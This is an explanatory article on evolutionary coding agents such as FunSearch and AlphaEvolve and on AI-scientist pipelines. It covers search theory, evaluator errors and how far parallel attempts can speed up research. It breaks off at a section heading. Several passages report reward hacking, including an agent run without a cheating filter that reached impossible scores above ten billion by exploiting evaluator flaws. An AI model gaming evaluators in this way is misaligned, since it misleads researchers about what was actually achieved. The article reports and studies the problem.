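# Evolutionary coding agents and parallel AI-scientist systems: what their results since 2023 show about speeding up research

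## Background: systems that propose and test many candidates

Evolutionary coding agents and parallel AI-scientist systems are programs that do research by trial and error on a large scale. They use a language model to write many possible solutions to a problem, run an automatic test on each one, and build on those that score best. A *language model*, such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including working computer code. Its output is partly random, so making the same request a hundred times produces a hundred somewhat different answers. Most of them may be mediocre, but that hardly matters if a computer can easily pick out the good ones.

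Since December 2023, researchers have used such systems to improve on published results in mathematics and to write entire research papers. How much time the systems save is a separate question. Research has usually required both trying many ideas and working through steps in sequence, and making many attempts at once does not replace the sequential steps.

### The loop on a small example

Researchers have tried many of these systems on a circle-packing puzzle, largely because an answer is easy to check. The goal is to place 26 circles, which may differ in size, inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.

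A *candidate* is one proposed solution that a computer can test. Here it is a short program that outputs a centre $(x_i, y_i)$ and a radius $r_i$ for each circle. An *evaluator* is the procedure that scores a candidate, usually code that runs it and returns a number. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system of that name, the instructions to the language model spell out the conditions for a valid answer:

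$$\min(x_i,\; y_i,\; 1 - x_i,\; 1 - y_i) \;\ge\; r_i \quad \text{for all } i$$

$$\sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2} \;\ge\; r_i + r_j \quad \text{for all } i \ne j$$

The first line requires every centre to be at least one radius away from all four sides, so that the circle lies inside the square, and the second requires that no two circles overlap. With 26 circles there are 325 pairs, which a computer checks in a tiny fraction of a second. The score is the sum of the radii if all the conditions hold and, under the rule in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), 0 if any of them fails.

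The puzzle is harder than it looks because a simple arrangement can be the best known for one number of circles but not for another. Four circles of radius 1/4 in a two-by-two grid score exactly 1, but the table of records in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square* lists 1.0068 for an arrangement with unequal sizes. For five circles, the same grid with a small circle in the central gap scores 1.1036, and nobody has found anything better. A similar arrangement of 26 circles (a five-by-five grid of radius 0.1, with one small circle in a gap) scores 2.5414, well below the record of 2.635983.

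Suppose a system starts from a program that prints that grid. It sends the language model the program and its score, with a request for a better version, and gets back four new programs. One overlaps two circles and scores 0. Two score slightly lower than the original. The last starts from staggered rows, passes the centres and radii to a standard numerical optimiser, and scores 2.60. The system stores that program and includes it in the next request. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) divides this cycle into five stages: choose an earlier program, assemble the request, call the model, run the evaluator, and save the result. A typical run repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. A *round* is one step of proposing and testing whose results must be known before the next step can begin.

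The *scaffold* is the code that controls the language model's input, the tools it can use and what happens to its output. Some researchers, including Ishibashi and colleagues, call it a "harness". The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to results. Ishibashi and colleagues tested two scaffolds with the same model and the same budget of 40 million tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, had the model write each program in a single reply and reached a score of 2.54142. Their own scaffold, Vesper, let the model run and debug its code before submitting it, and reached 2.63599. They made only two runs per setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain. OpenEvolve's score matches, to five decimals, that of the grid with one small circle in a gap, so after some 1,500 candidates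 it had apparently found nothing better than an arrangement a person might try first.

Two more terms help explain how a search can go wrong. The *search space* is the set of candidates a system can reach, given how someone set up the problem. If the starting code fixed all the circles to one size, no number of attempts would reach 2.635983. *Reward hacking* means scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by solving the intended problem. Because the circles cannot cover more than the area of the square, 26 of them cannot score above $\sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$, but Ishibashi and colleagues recorded scores above ten billion when they ran Vesper without a filter for cheating.

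Smaller differences in what evaluators accept as valid are harder to spot. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that when checking for overlaps, OpenEvolve's evaluator tolerates errors of up to a millionth, the evaluator of another system, ShinkaEvolve, allows up to a ten-millionth, and AlphaEvolve's allows none. ShinkaEvolve's headline score of 2.635983283 is slightly above the Packomania record, probably because of its evaluator's tolerance.

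Recent gains on the circle-packing puzzle have been small. The best score before AlphaEvolve was 2.634, AlphaEvolve raised it to 2.635863, and later work has added about 0.0001. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems, notes that further gains on circle packing depend largely on how much computing is used. The puzzle is a good way to explain these systems and a fair way to compare them, but it is a poor measure of how fast research goes.

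### Width, depth and elapsed time

The simplest way to use many attempts is *best-of-n*, which means making n independent attempts and keeping the one the evaluator scores highest. For tasks that an attempt either solves or fails, researchers often report *pass@k*, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k can make a system look better than it is, because it counts a task as solved even if nobody could have told which attempt was correct. With best-of-n, the system returns a correct attempt only if the evaluator scores it highest.

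Best-of-n is one end of a range. *Width* is the number of attempts or searches that run side by side, and *depth* is the number of successive rounds in each. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, write the trade-off as

$$C = T \cdot N$$

where $C$ is the total number of calls to the language model, $T$ the number of rounds and $N$ the number of attempts per round. Setting $T = 1$ gives best-of-n. Setting $T = C$ gives a single line of work in which every attempt can learn from all the earlier ones.

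The two ends cost about the same and take very different amounts of time. *Wall-clock time* is elapsed time from start to finish, as distinct from the total computing used. Suppose that one attempt with its test takes five minutes, that machines are plentiful, and that the budget is 512 calls:

| Depth (rounds) | Width (attempts per round) | Total calls | Shortest wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
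| 1 | 512 | 512 | 5 minutes |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 512 | 1 | 512 | 42 hours 40 minutes |

The last column is the length of the *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. The only ways to shorten it are to make its steps faster or to use fewer of them, so adding machines doesn't help.

Running attempts in parallel saves time. Ishibashi and colleagues ran four Vesper agents at once and finished the work 3.2 to 3.9 times sooner than they estimated one agent would have. In the heaviest setting, the time fell from an estimated 70 hours to about 20. These figures are for a fixed amount of work, but researchers want to know how soon they will reach a given result. Georgiev and colleagues came closer to measuring that when they ran AlphaEvolve on one problem in mathematical analysis with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. Runs with more threads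 passed the best published bound much sooner but used more model calls in total to get there. The results were noisy, and a cheap model could solve the problem for a few dollars.

### Four families of system

The systems differ mainly in what they propose and in what tests it.

In an evolutionary coding agent, a language model rewrites earlier programs, an evaluator program scores the results, and the high-scoring programs become the basis for the next rewrites, as in the circle example. This method suits problems that are hard to solve but "easy to evaluate" (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). Both generating and scoring programs are easy to spread over many machines. Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran their system, FunSearch, with 15 processes that requested programs from the model and 150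 that scored them.

Best-of-n agent scaffolds run several copies of an agent on the same task and keep the complete attempt that scores best under a test suite or scoring script. An agent here is a language model that can take many actions in sequence, such as editing files and running commands. The copies start from the same point and don't see one another's work, although each may go through a long chain of dependent steps. The boundary with evolutionary coding agents is loose, since Vesper puts full agents inside an evolutionary loop.

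Automated experiment loops propose changes to an experiment, often to the code that trains a small AI model, and test each change by running the experiment. When the change is to training code, the system trains the model for a fixed time, measures its errors on data kept out of the training, and keeps the change if the errors have fallen. This test takes longer than checking a packing and is less certain, because two runs of identical code can give slightly different results, so a small improvement may be luck.

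AI-scientist pipelines generate ideas, run experiments, analyze the results and write papers, with little or no human work in between. No short piece of code can tell whether the findings they propose are true, new or interesting, so their designers commonly use a language model instead to grade the paper as a referee would. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments through June 2026, these systems have become far better at producing papers than at verifying them. One pipeline, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours, but fully automated systems had not consistently met the acceptance standards of major venues.

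Success in one family may not carry over to another. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on algorithm discovery and found the successes concentrated where evaluation is fast and reliable, as in routing and scheduling. They considered it an open question whether this success would extend to problems with expensive or noisy tests. Much AI research relies on such tests.

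### A short line of descent

The idea of breeding programs is much older than language models.

- From the 1980s, researchers in genetic programming kept populations of programs, altered and recombined their parts at random, and selected the fittest. Language models later replaced the random alterations with rewrites that draw on knowledge of how code works.
- In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which applied this combination to open problems in mathematics.
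- In August 2024 *The AI Scientist* (2024) presented a pipeline that runs from the idea to the finished paper.
- In May 2025 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a successor to FunSearch that rewrites whole code bases where FunSearch had evolved single functions.
- In March 2026 autoresearch put an agent to work on the training code of a small language model, on a single graphics processor.
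- By late 2026 the approach was a commercial product: AlphaEvolve had become generally available to Google Cloud customers in July, according to an update to the launch post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

### The question

If AI systems do AI research, can thousands of simultaneous attempts replace the steps that people take one after another, or will some steps still depend on the results of earlier ones?

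Suppose a result needs three ideas in sequence, and each has a one-in-ten chance of turning up in any attempt once the previous idea is in place. A single attempt finds all three one time in a thousand. Best-of-n therefore needs about 1,000 attempts, all in one round, while a system that builds on its partial successes needs roughly 30, normally spread over three rounds or more. Anyone with spare computing capacity might well run the 1,000. But if the result needs thirty ideas, the chance of finding them all in one attempt is one in $10^{30}$, which is too small for any amount of hardware to overcome. A better model changes these numbers, because it may cover in one attempt what used to take ten steps. How much a system gains by building on partial successes therefore depends on how long the chains of ideas in real research are, and on how much of a chain one attempt can cover.

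Systems that propose and test many candidates matter for how fast AI could improve through software alone. New chip factories take years to build, whereas a better training program can run on existing chips the same day. If AI systems find such programs, and the resulting models are better at finding the next ones, progress could compound without new hardware. AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, is a modest example. Google DeepMind reported that the system sped up one heavily used calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

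Whether such gains could compound quickly depends on how much of the research must be done in sequence. If many parallel attempts can replace most of the sequential steps, a company with enough chips could do years of research in much less time. But some experiments, such as full-scale training runs, must finish before the next one can be chosen, and running more attempts in parallel does not make them finish sooner.

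## What theory says parallel attempts can gain

A few short formulas, most of them older than language models, show how much parallel attempts can gain. They assume that attempts are independent and of constant quality. Real systems violate both assumptions, but the formulas still show where extra machines help and where they stop helping.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose each attempt solves a problem with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call *coverage*, is

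$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p = 0.001$ of success, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and about 3,000 give 95%. In this best case for parallel search, a problem where each attempt is a tenth as likely to succeed needs about ten times as many attempts but takes no longer if enough machines run them in parallel.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems that users had reported in open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% within 250. If every problem had had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved about 97%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar result in mathematics, where a small Llama model had an average success rate of 27%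 per attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96% of them. The actual success rates gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Hard problems also change the shape of the curve. In several experiments the average pass@k over a set of tasks followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks in proportion to $k^{-b}$. On any single task, though, the chance of failure falls exponentially, which is much faster. A task with a 50% success rate has a 0.1% chance of remaining unsolved after 10 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to the mix of tasks. After $k$ attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success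 rate below about $1/k$, so the curve depends on how many such tasks there are. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share is $1/(k+1)$, or 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent $b$ appears when the density of tasks with success rate $p$ behaves like $p^{\,b-1}$ near $p = 0$ and, under mild conditions, only then. With $b = 0.5$, cutting the unsolved share tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

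A researcher with a single open problem faces something similar, because nobody knows the problem's $p$. Suppose that before the search every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After 1,000 failures, the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 attempts will succeed is only about 50%, since the failures are evidence that the problem is hard.

### The best of many scores

Many research problems have no clear line between success and failure, only better and worse scores. If the scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected best of $n$ lies a certain number of standard deviations above the mean. No simple exact formula exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give one that is accurate up to 100 million attempts:

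$$m_n \approx (0.2069 \ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

| Attempts | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 0.6 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts raises the expected best score by less than the one before, because the tail of a normal distribution thins out faster and faster. About one attempt in 44 scores more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 more than 3, and one in 32,000 more than 4. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives a simple upper bound on the expected best of $n$ attempts, $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. Doubling this bound requires raising $n$ to the fourth power.

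This result assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. If a few attempts are vastly better than the rest, as some people believe of research ideas, making ten times as many attempts can gain much more. If scores have a hard ceiling, as in circle packing, it can gain almost nothing.

As with the three ideas in sequence, working in several rounds can take far fewer attempts. Suppose a system makes 10 attempts, keeps the best, makes 10 variations on it, and continues this way. Each set of variations has scores centered on the parent's score, with the same spread as the first 10. After four rounds, or 40 attempts, the system has gained $4 \times 1.54 \approx 6.2$ standard deviations. A single round of 100 million attempts gains only 5.7.

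That comparison overstates the gain from rounds, because it assumes that a variation is on average as good as its parent. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and scored every version on 600 test items not used for selection. Depending on the setting, only 4 to 39% of new versions after the first rewrite improved on the one they were meant to replace, and new versions scored on average 0.2 to 13.5 percentage points lower. Such a loss reduces the gain from every round, and if it is large enough, a system needs many attempts per round to make much progress.

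### Rounds and elapsed time

Let $R$ be the number of rounds, $g$ the time to generate a candidate and $e$ the time to test it. Even with unlimited workers, the search takes at least

$$R\,(g + e)$$

Take one minute for generation and compare a five-minute test, such as a short training run of a small model, with a two-week test, such as a large training run or a laboratory experiment:

| | Five-minute test | Two-week test |
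|---|---|---|
| Time for 10 rounds | 1 hour | 20 weeks |
| Time for 50 rounds | 5 hours | 1 year 11 months |
| Rounds possible in a year | about 87,600 | 26 |

If the language model wrote its candidates instantly, 50 rounds would take 50 minutes less with either test. That is a sixth of the total time with the short test and a negligible part with the long one.

One way to use parallel machines to save time is to start the follow-up experiment for every result a round might give, instead of waiting for the actual result. If each round has ten possible outcomes that call for different follow-ups, running two rounds at once takes about ten times as many experiments in the second round, and running six at once takes about 100,000 times as many in the sixth. So spare machines can save the time of a few rounds but not dozens, unless the system can predict most of the results, in which case it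 has little need for the experiments. The other way is to replace the long test with a shorter one, which gives less reliable scores.

Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, extends the argument to a whole project. If a share $q$ of the work can run in parallel on $W$ workers and the rest cannot, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1 - q) + q/W}$$

A project might take one worker 100 days, with 90 spent on experiments that can run in parallel and 10 on setting up the evaluator, deciding what to try and checking the winner. Ten workers would finish it in 19 days and 100 workers in just under 11. Unlimited workers would still need 10 days, so the project can't go more than ten times faster unless someone shortens those 10 days.

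Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. This describes evolutionary search fairly well, since extra machines are often used to try more candidates rather than to finish sooner. The benefit then has to come from coverage or from the best of many scores, subject to the limits already described.

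### Errors in the evaluator

Coverage, like pass@k, leaves out the task of picking the correct candidate. Suppose that the evaluator passes every correct candidate and also passes a wrong one with probability $f$. A randomly chosen passing candidate is then correct with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $f = 2\%$, 10,000 attempts produce on average 100 correct candidates that pass and 198 wrong ones that pass, so the choice is right about 34% of the time. Making a million attempts multiplies both numbers by 100 and leaves the percentage where it was. Iyengar also derived the chance of submitting a correct candidate after any number of attempts, which for this example gives:

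| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the chosen candidate is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |

The evaluator's errors barely matter when there are few attempts, because usually none pass, but with enough attempts they become all that matters. To raise the ceiling from 34% to 90%, the false-pass rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.11%, or to about 0.011% if the problem were ten times harder. The problems that need the most attempts therefore also need the most accurate evaluators.

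A second test with the same 2% false-pass rate would lift the ceiling to 96% if its errors were independent of the first test's. That is unlikely when the judges are language models. Iyengar found that about a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight models. A majority vote among such judges can even lower the ceiling, which happens whenever it raises the ratio of wrong passes to right ones. It did so on those problems, but not on a set of science questions.

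Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested how much repeated attempts can gain in practice. They had models write short programs until one passed the standard tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model.

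Stroebl and colleagues also showed why it can be better to stop early. In their worked example, based on measurements of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (the model succeeds 87% of the time) and 42% are hard (it succeeds 13% of the time), and the tests catch three quarters of wrong programs. After the tests reject one program, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after a second rejection it reaches 97%. A third attempt is then more likely to produce a wrong program that passes the tests (21%) than a correct one (15%). If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is better to stop after two rejections.

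These programs and models are old, and better models make fewer errors of this kind. The formula still holds, but it matters little where false passes almost never happen, because any gain in coverage is then a gain in results. The standard example is a program that checks formal proofs. Checking that 26 circles don't overlap comes close if the evaluator allows no tolerance.

Many systems select the highest-scoring candidate rather than choosing at random among those that pass. Iyengar shows that the ceiling is then the share of candidates at the very top of the score range that are correct. This share can be higher or much lower than the share among all passing candidates. If even one candidate in a million gets an extremely high score through a flaw in the evaluator, a long enough search will find and select it.

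### Noisy scores

An evaluator can also be right on average and wrong by a random amount each time. Picking the highest of many such scores favours candidates that were lucky, so the winner's score is on average too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. Suppose true quality varies between candidates with standard deviation $\sigma$, and measurement adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\tau$. In the simplest case of the model that Hu and Tang use, the winner's true quality exceeds the average by

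$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\; m_n$$

and its score overstates its quality by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}\; m_n$$

where $m_n$ is the expected best from the earlier table. If noise and true quality vary equally, the best of 1,000 candidates appears to be 4.6 standard deviations (in units of $\sigma$) above average and is really 2.3 above. If the noise is three times as large, the winner appears to be 10.3 above and is really 1.0 above.

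In that noisier case, the same 1,000 tests gain more when used on fewer candidates. Testing 100 candidates ten times each raises the expected true gain from 1.0 to 1.8, because averaging each candidate's results reduces the noise.

The effect can be large in practice. In a preregistered study by Hu and Tang, the final score on the items used for selection exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the loop used 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. *Feedback Over Form* (2026), which used evolutionary search to arrange small language models into programming pipelines, reports that scores fell by 5 to 7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one.

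In the simple model, more candidates still lead to a better winner, even though its score is inflated. This is no longer guaranteed when the score is a poor guide to quality. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) compared brute-force search through thousands of candidates with language models that proposed between 10 and 270, and used a very short training run to choose among them. In one setting, scores from the short run had almost no correlation with results from longer training, and brute force had the highest average score in the short run but the lowest average result in the longer one. The experiment could not determine whether brute force did worse because of the selection or because the language models proposed better candidates.

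### Duplicated effort

Economists describe a different loss. When many researchers work at the same time, some of them make the same discovery, and only the first copy adds anything. In a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the rate of new discoveries is proportional to

$$L^{\lambda}$$

where $L$ is the amount of research effort at a given moment and $\lambda$, the *duplication exponent*, lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a hundred times the effort yields a hundred times the output. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it yields ten times the output, and a hundredfold gain takes 10,000 times the effort. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a hundred times the effort yields about 32 times the output. Estimates of the exponent for AI research belong with the evidence on whole research programmes.

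A simple model shows where such an exponent might come from. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ideas and each attempt finds one at random. One hundred attempts find about 95 different ideas, and 10,000 attempts find practically all 1,000. Going from 1 attempt to 100 therefore multiplies the number of ideas found by about 95, which corresponds to an exponent of nearly 1. Going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by only about 10.5, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.5. The exponent falls as a field becomes crowded and can rise again when a discovery opens up new ideas.

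AI systems could be worse than people in this respect, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Using a different model does not necessarily help. Iyengar found that the success rates of a Llama model and a Gemma model on individual mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two mostly failed on the same problems. But copies can read a shared record of everything the others have tried, which human laboratories can rarely do.

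### Learning between attempts

The formulas for coverage and for the best of many scores assume that later attempts don't use the results of earlier ones. Evolutionary coding agents deliberately break this assumption by adding earlier results to the request sent to the model. This can raise the success probability $p$ during the run, so fewer attempts may be enough. *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe* (Ellis and Castro, 2026) shows that the coverage formula is the special case of such a search in which the request never changes.

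Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, worked out one way this can happen. They treat a language model as a mixture of the different kinds of writer in its training data. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds, and only one can find the right answer, which it does one time in a hundred. An ordinary attempt then succeeds one time in a thousand. If the system feeds its higher-scoring answers back to the model, and these come mostly from the right kind of writer, the model imitates that kind more often and its success rate approaches one in a hundred. No method that makes all its attempts from the original request can do this. In this example, feedback reduces the number of attempts needed by at most a factor of ten, and this depends on an evaluator that gives partial credit. On one of Ellis and Castro's test problems, the evaluator scored every candidate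 zero, and neither a better model nor a better search method made any progress.

For the same total number of attempts, parallel search cannot beat the best possible sequential search, because one searcher could try the same candidates in turn. *Failing to Explore* (2026) proves this for two kinds of search puzzle. But the proof does not account for elapsed time, and real systems fall far short of the best possible sequential search. Learning from earlier results can also send a run in a poor direction, because a program that scores well early on influences every later attempt. On a shape-packing problem, Ellis and Castro found that runs with identical settings ended in two clusters, near 44 and near 72 points, with a mean of 58. If half of the runs end in the higher cluster, as that mean suggests, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five independent runs will reach it.

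Width therefore helps even systems that learn, but more as separate searches than as many single attempts. No formula gives the right number of searches in advance. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three search methods on five tasks in *Evolution or Illusion?* and found that the best split between width and depth varied with the method, the task and the budget size.

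## How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs

FunSearch runs ten searches in parallel, and each builds on its own earlier results. AlphaEvolve takes the same approach with larger programs, stronger models and tests that take much longer to run.

### The one function that FunSearch rewrites

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch on the *cap set problem*, which concerns lists of $n$ numbers, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The task is to select as many lists as possible so that no three different ones add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Mathematicians know the size of the largest such selection only up to $n = 6$. For $n = 8$ there are 6,561 lists, and far too many possible selections to try every one.

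The user writes an evaluator, which here counts the chosen lists, and a *skeleton*, which is a fixed program with one function left open. In outline, the skeleton for cap sets is:

```
build_set(n):
    compute priority(v, n) for every list v
    chosen = empty set
    while any list is still allowed:
        add the allowed list with the highest priority
        rule out every list that would complete a forbidden triple
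    return chosen
```

The language model writes only the `priority` function. The skeleton never builds an invalid set, whatever the model writes, so a bad function only leads to a small set.

The starting function gives every list a priority of 0. The skeleton then works through the lists in numerical order and ends up with exactly those that contain no 2, which makes 256 lists for $n = 8$. The best function that FunSearch found gives 512. For $n = 9$ the starting function gives 512, and the supplement by Romera-Paredes and colleagues prints an evolved one that gives 1,082. Rewritten for readability, it is:

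```
priority(v, 9):
    A, B = first three numbers of v, next three numbers of v
    w  = count of nonzero numbers in v
    s1 = count of nonzero numbers in A and B together
    s3 = 2 × count of nonzero numbers in A
    s4 = A1×B1 + A2×B2 + A3×B3
    s5 = count of numbers in A that equal the last number of v
    replace each of these five by its remainder after division by 3
    return 9×w − 27×s1 + 27×s3 + 9×s4 + s5
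```

It is hard to see why the function works, but it is far shorter than the 1,082 lists it produces, and a person can study it. While reading an evolved function for a related problem, the researchers noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically. They rewrote the skeleton to consider only symmetric solutions, and the smaller search space let FunSearch reach larger cases. The researchers did this themselves between runs, and the loop would not have done it on its own.

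The skeleton also excludes many possible programs. For example, `priority` has no access to the lists already chosen, so it cannot adapt as the set grows. The researchers also tried functions that could adapt, but got no better results.

### From stored programs to a new one

FunSearch sends the model a prompt that looks like an unfinished source file. The file contains two earlier versions of the function, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower-scoring one first, followed by only the opening line of `priority_v2`. The model completes the file, and the obvious continuation is a better version. The prompt contains very little information about the problem itself. FunSearch draws four replies to each prompt and sends each to an evaluator, which by default allows 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory. FunSearch discards programs that crash or exceed the limits.

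FunSearch divides its stored programs among ten *islands*, separate populations that all start from the user's initial program. For each request, it takes the two earlier versions that the model builds on from one island and stores the new program there. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This happens about a dozen times in a two-day run, and the islands exchange no programs between resets.

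Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that get identical scores on every test input into clusters. It picks cluster $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$P_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1\left(1 - \frac{m \bmod 30{,}000}{30{,}000}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of programs the island has stored. Within the cluster it favours shorter programs. A lower $T$ concentrates the choice on the top scores. If the score is the size of a single cap set, then even at the highest value of $T$ a cluster that is one list ahead of another is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. An island therefore works almost entirely from its leading clusters, and much of the variety has to come from having ten islands.

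Mechanisms that preserve diversity are more necessary when language models rewrite programs, because the models' rewrites tend to push programs towards particular structures. According to *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), researchers have used such mechanisms for as long as they have used language models this way.

### What runs in parallel and what waits

FunSearch has three kinds of worker that run asynchronously: a database, samplers that call the model, and evaluators. A sampler sends its four programs to randomly chosen evaluators, then immediately gets another prompt from the database without waiting for the scores. The only wait that extra machines cannot remove is that an evaluator must score a program before FunSearch can build on it.

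In their supplement, Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a large run, which generates and tests about 2 million programs, takes two days with 15 copies of StarCoder, an openly available model, each on its own graphics processor, and 160 evaluators on ordinary servers. The run would cost $800 to $1,400, less than a tenth of a cent per program, and use 250 to 500 kilowatt-hours of energy. If the evaluators were busy throughout, a single one would need 320 days to run the same tests.

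By those figures, a test took at most 14 seconds on average, so about 12,500 could run one after another in two days. Because tests were this short, FunSearch could run many in sequence as well as in parallel.

Repeating whole runs widens the search further. Only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of size 512 for $n = 8$. At that rate, it takes about 80 runs to have a 90% chance of at least one success. Other problems were much easier. FunSearch beat the two standard methods for packing items into bins in all ten runs.

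### Which parts of FunSearch matter

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much worse the system performs without it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran their ablations on a search for a particular collection of 3,003 lists that mathematicians can use to build large cap sets in many dimensions. They ran each version of the system five times.

| Version | Runs that found the complete collection |
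|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program per request | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (always the user's original request) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton (the model must write code that outputs the whole ordering) | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder in place of Google's Codey model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are too few for these counts to mean much, since a version with a true success rate of 40% would fail all five times in about 8% of cases. The average collection sizes are more informative. They fell most without the skeleton and without evolution, while the single-island version still found large collections.

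The researchers also replaced the model with random edits of the kind used in genetic programming. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run had stalled at least 240 lists short of the target. The researchers had expected random edits to do worse, and credited the skeleton and the selection method for the result. The random version also took a good deal of manual work, because they kept finding operations they had to add.

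### What AlphaEvolve changed

The white paper by Google DeepMind compares the two systems point by point. The main differences are:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that changes | one Python function of 10 to 20 lines | up to hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any language |
| Models | one small, fast model; larger ones brought no benefit | a fast and a strong model together |
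| Contents of a request | earlier programs | earlier programs, scores, instructions, background |
| Goals | one score | several scores at once |
| Test of one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one processor | can take hours on many |
| Model outputs per problem | millions | thousands |

In one of the white paper's examples, a program trains a neural network to recognise images. The user puts comments in the file to mark the code that may change, including the network's design and training settings. The evaluation function is outside the markers.

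AlphaEvolve selects a current program from its database, which classifies 86.2% of images correctly, and an earlier one with 79.6% as an additional example. It puts both programs and their scores into a request. The user can add equations or research papers, and can supply several wordings of the instructions for the system to choose from at random. A model can also write part of the instructions, and AlphaEvolve evolves the model-written parts in a separate database.

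One of the Gemini models replies with a short explanation and a list of edits, known as a *diff*. Each edit gives the exact lines to find and their replacements. In this example, one edit raises the number of blocks in the network from three to six, and another changes the training method to one that penalises large weights. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, and the evaluator trains and tests the new network. The program then goes into the database with its scores, and later requests can draw on it whatever the result.

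In May 2025 AlphaEvolve used two models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose speed allowed more candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but made better suggestions. Georgiev and colleagues later compared a strong and a cheap model on a problem in mathematical analysis. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only strong models sometimes did worse than mixed runs, possibly because the weaker model added variety.

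### Tests in stages and several scores

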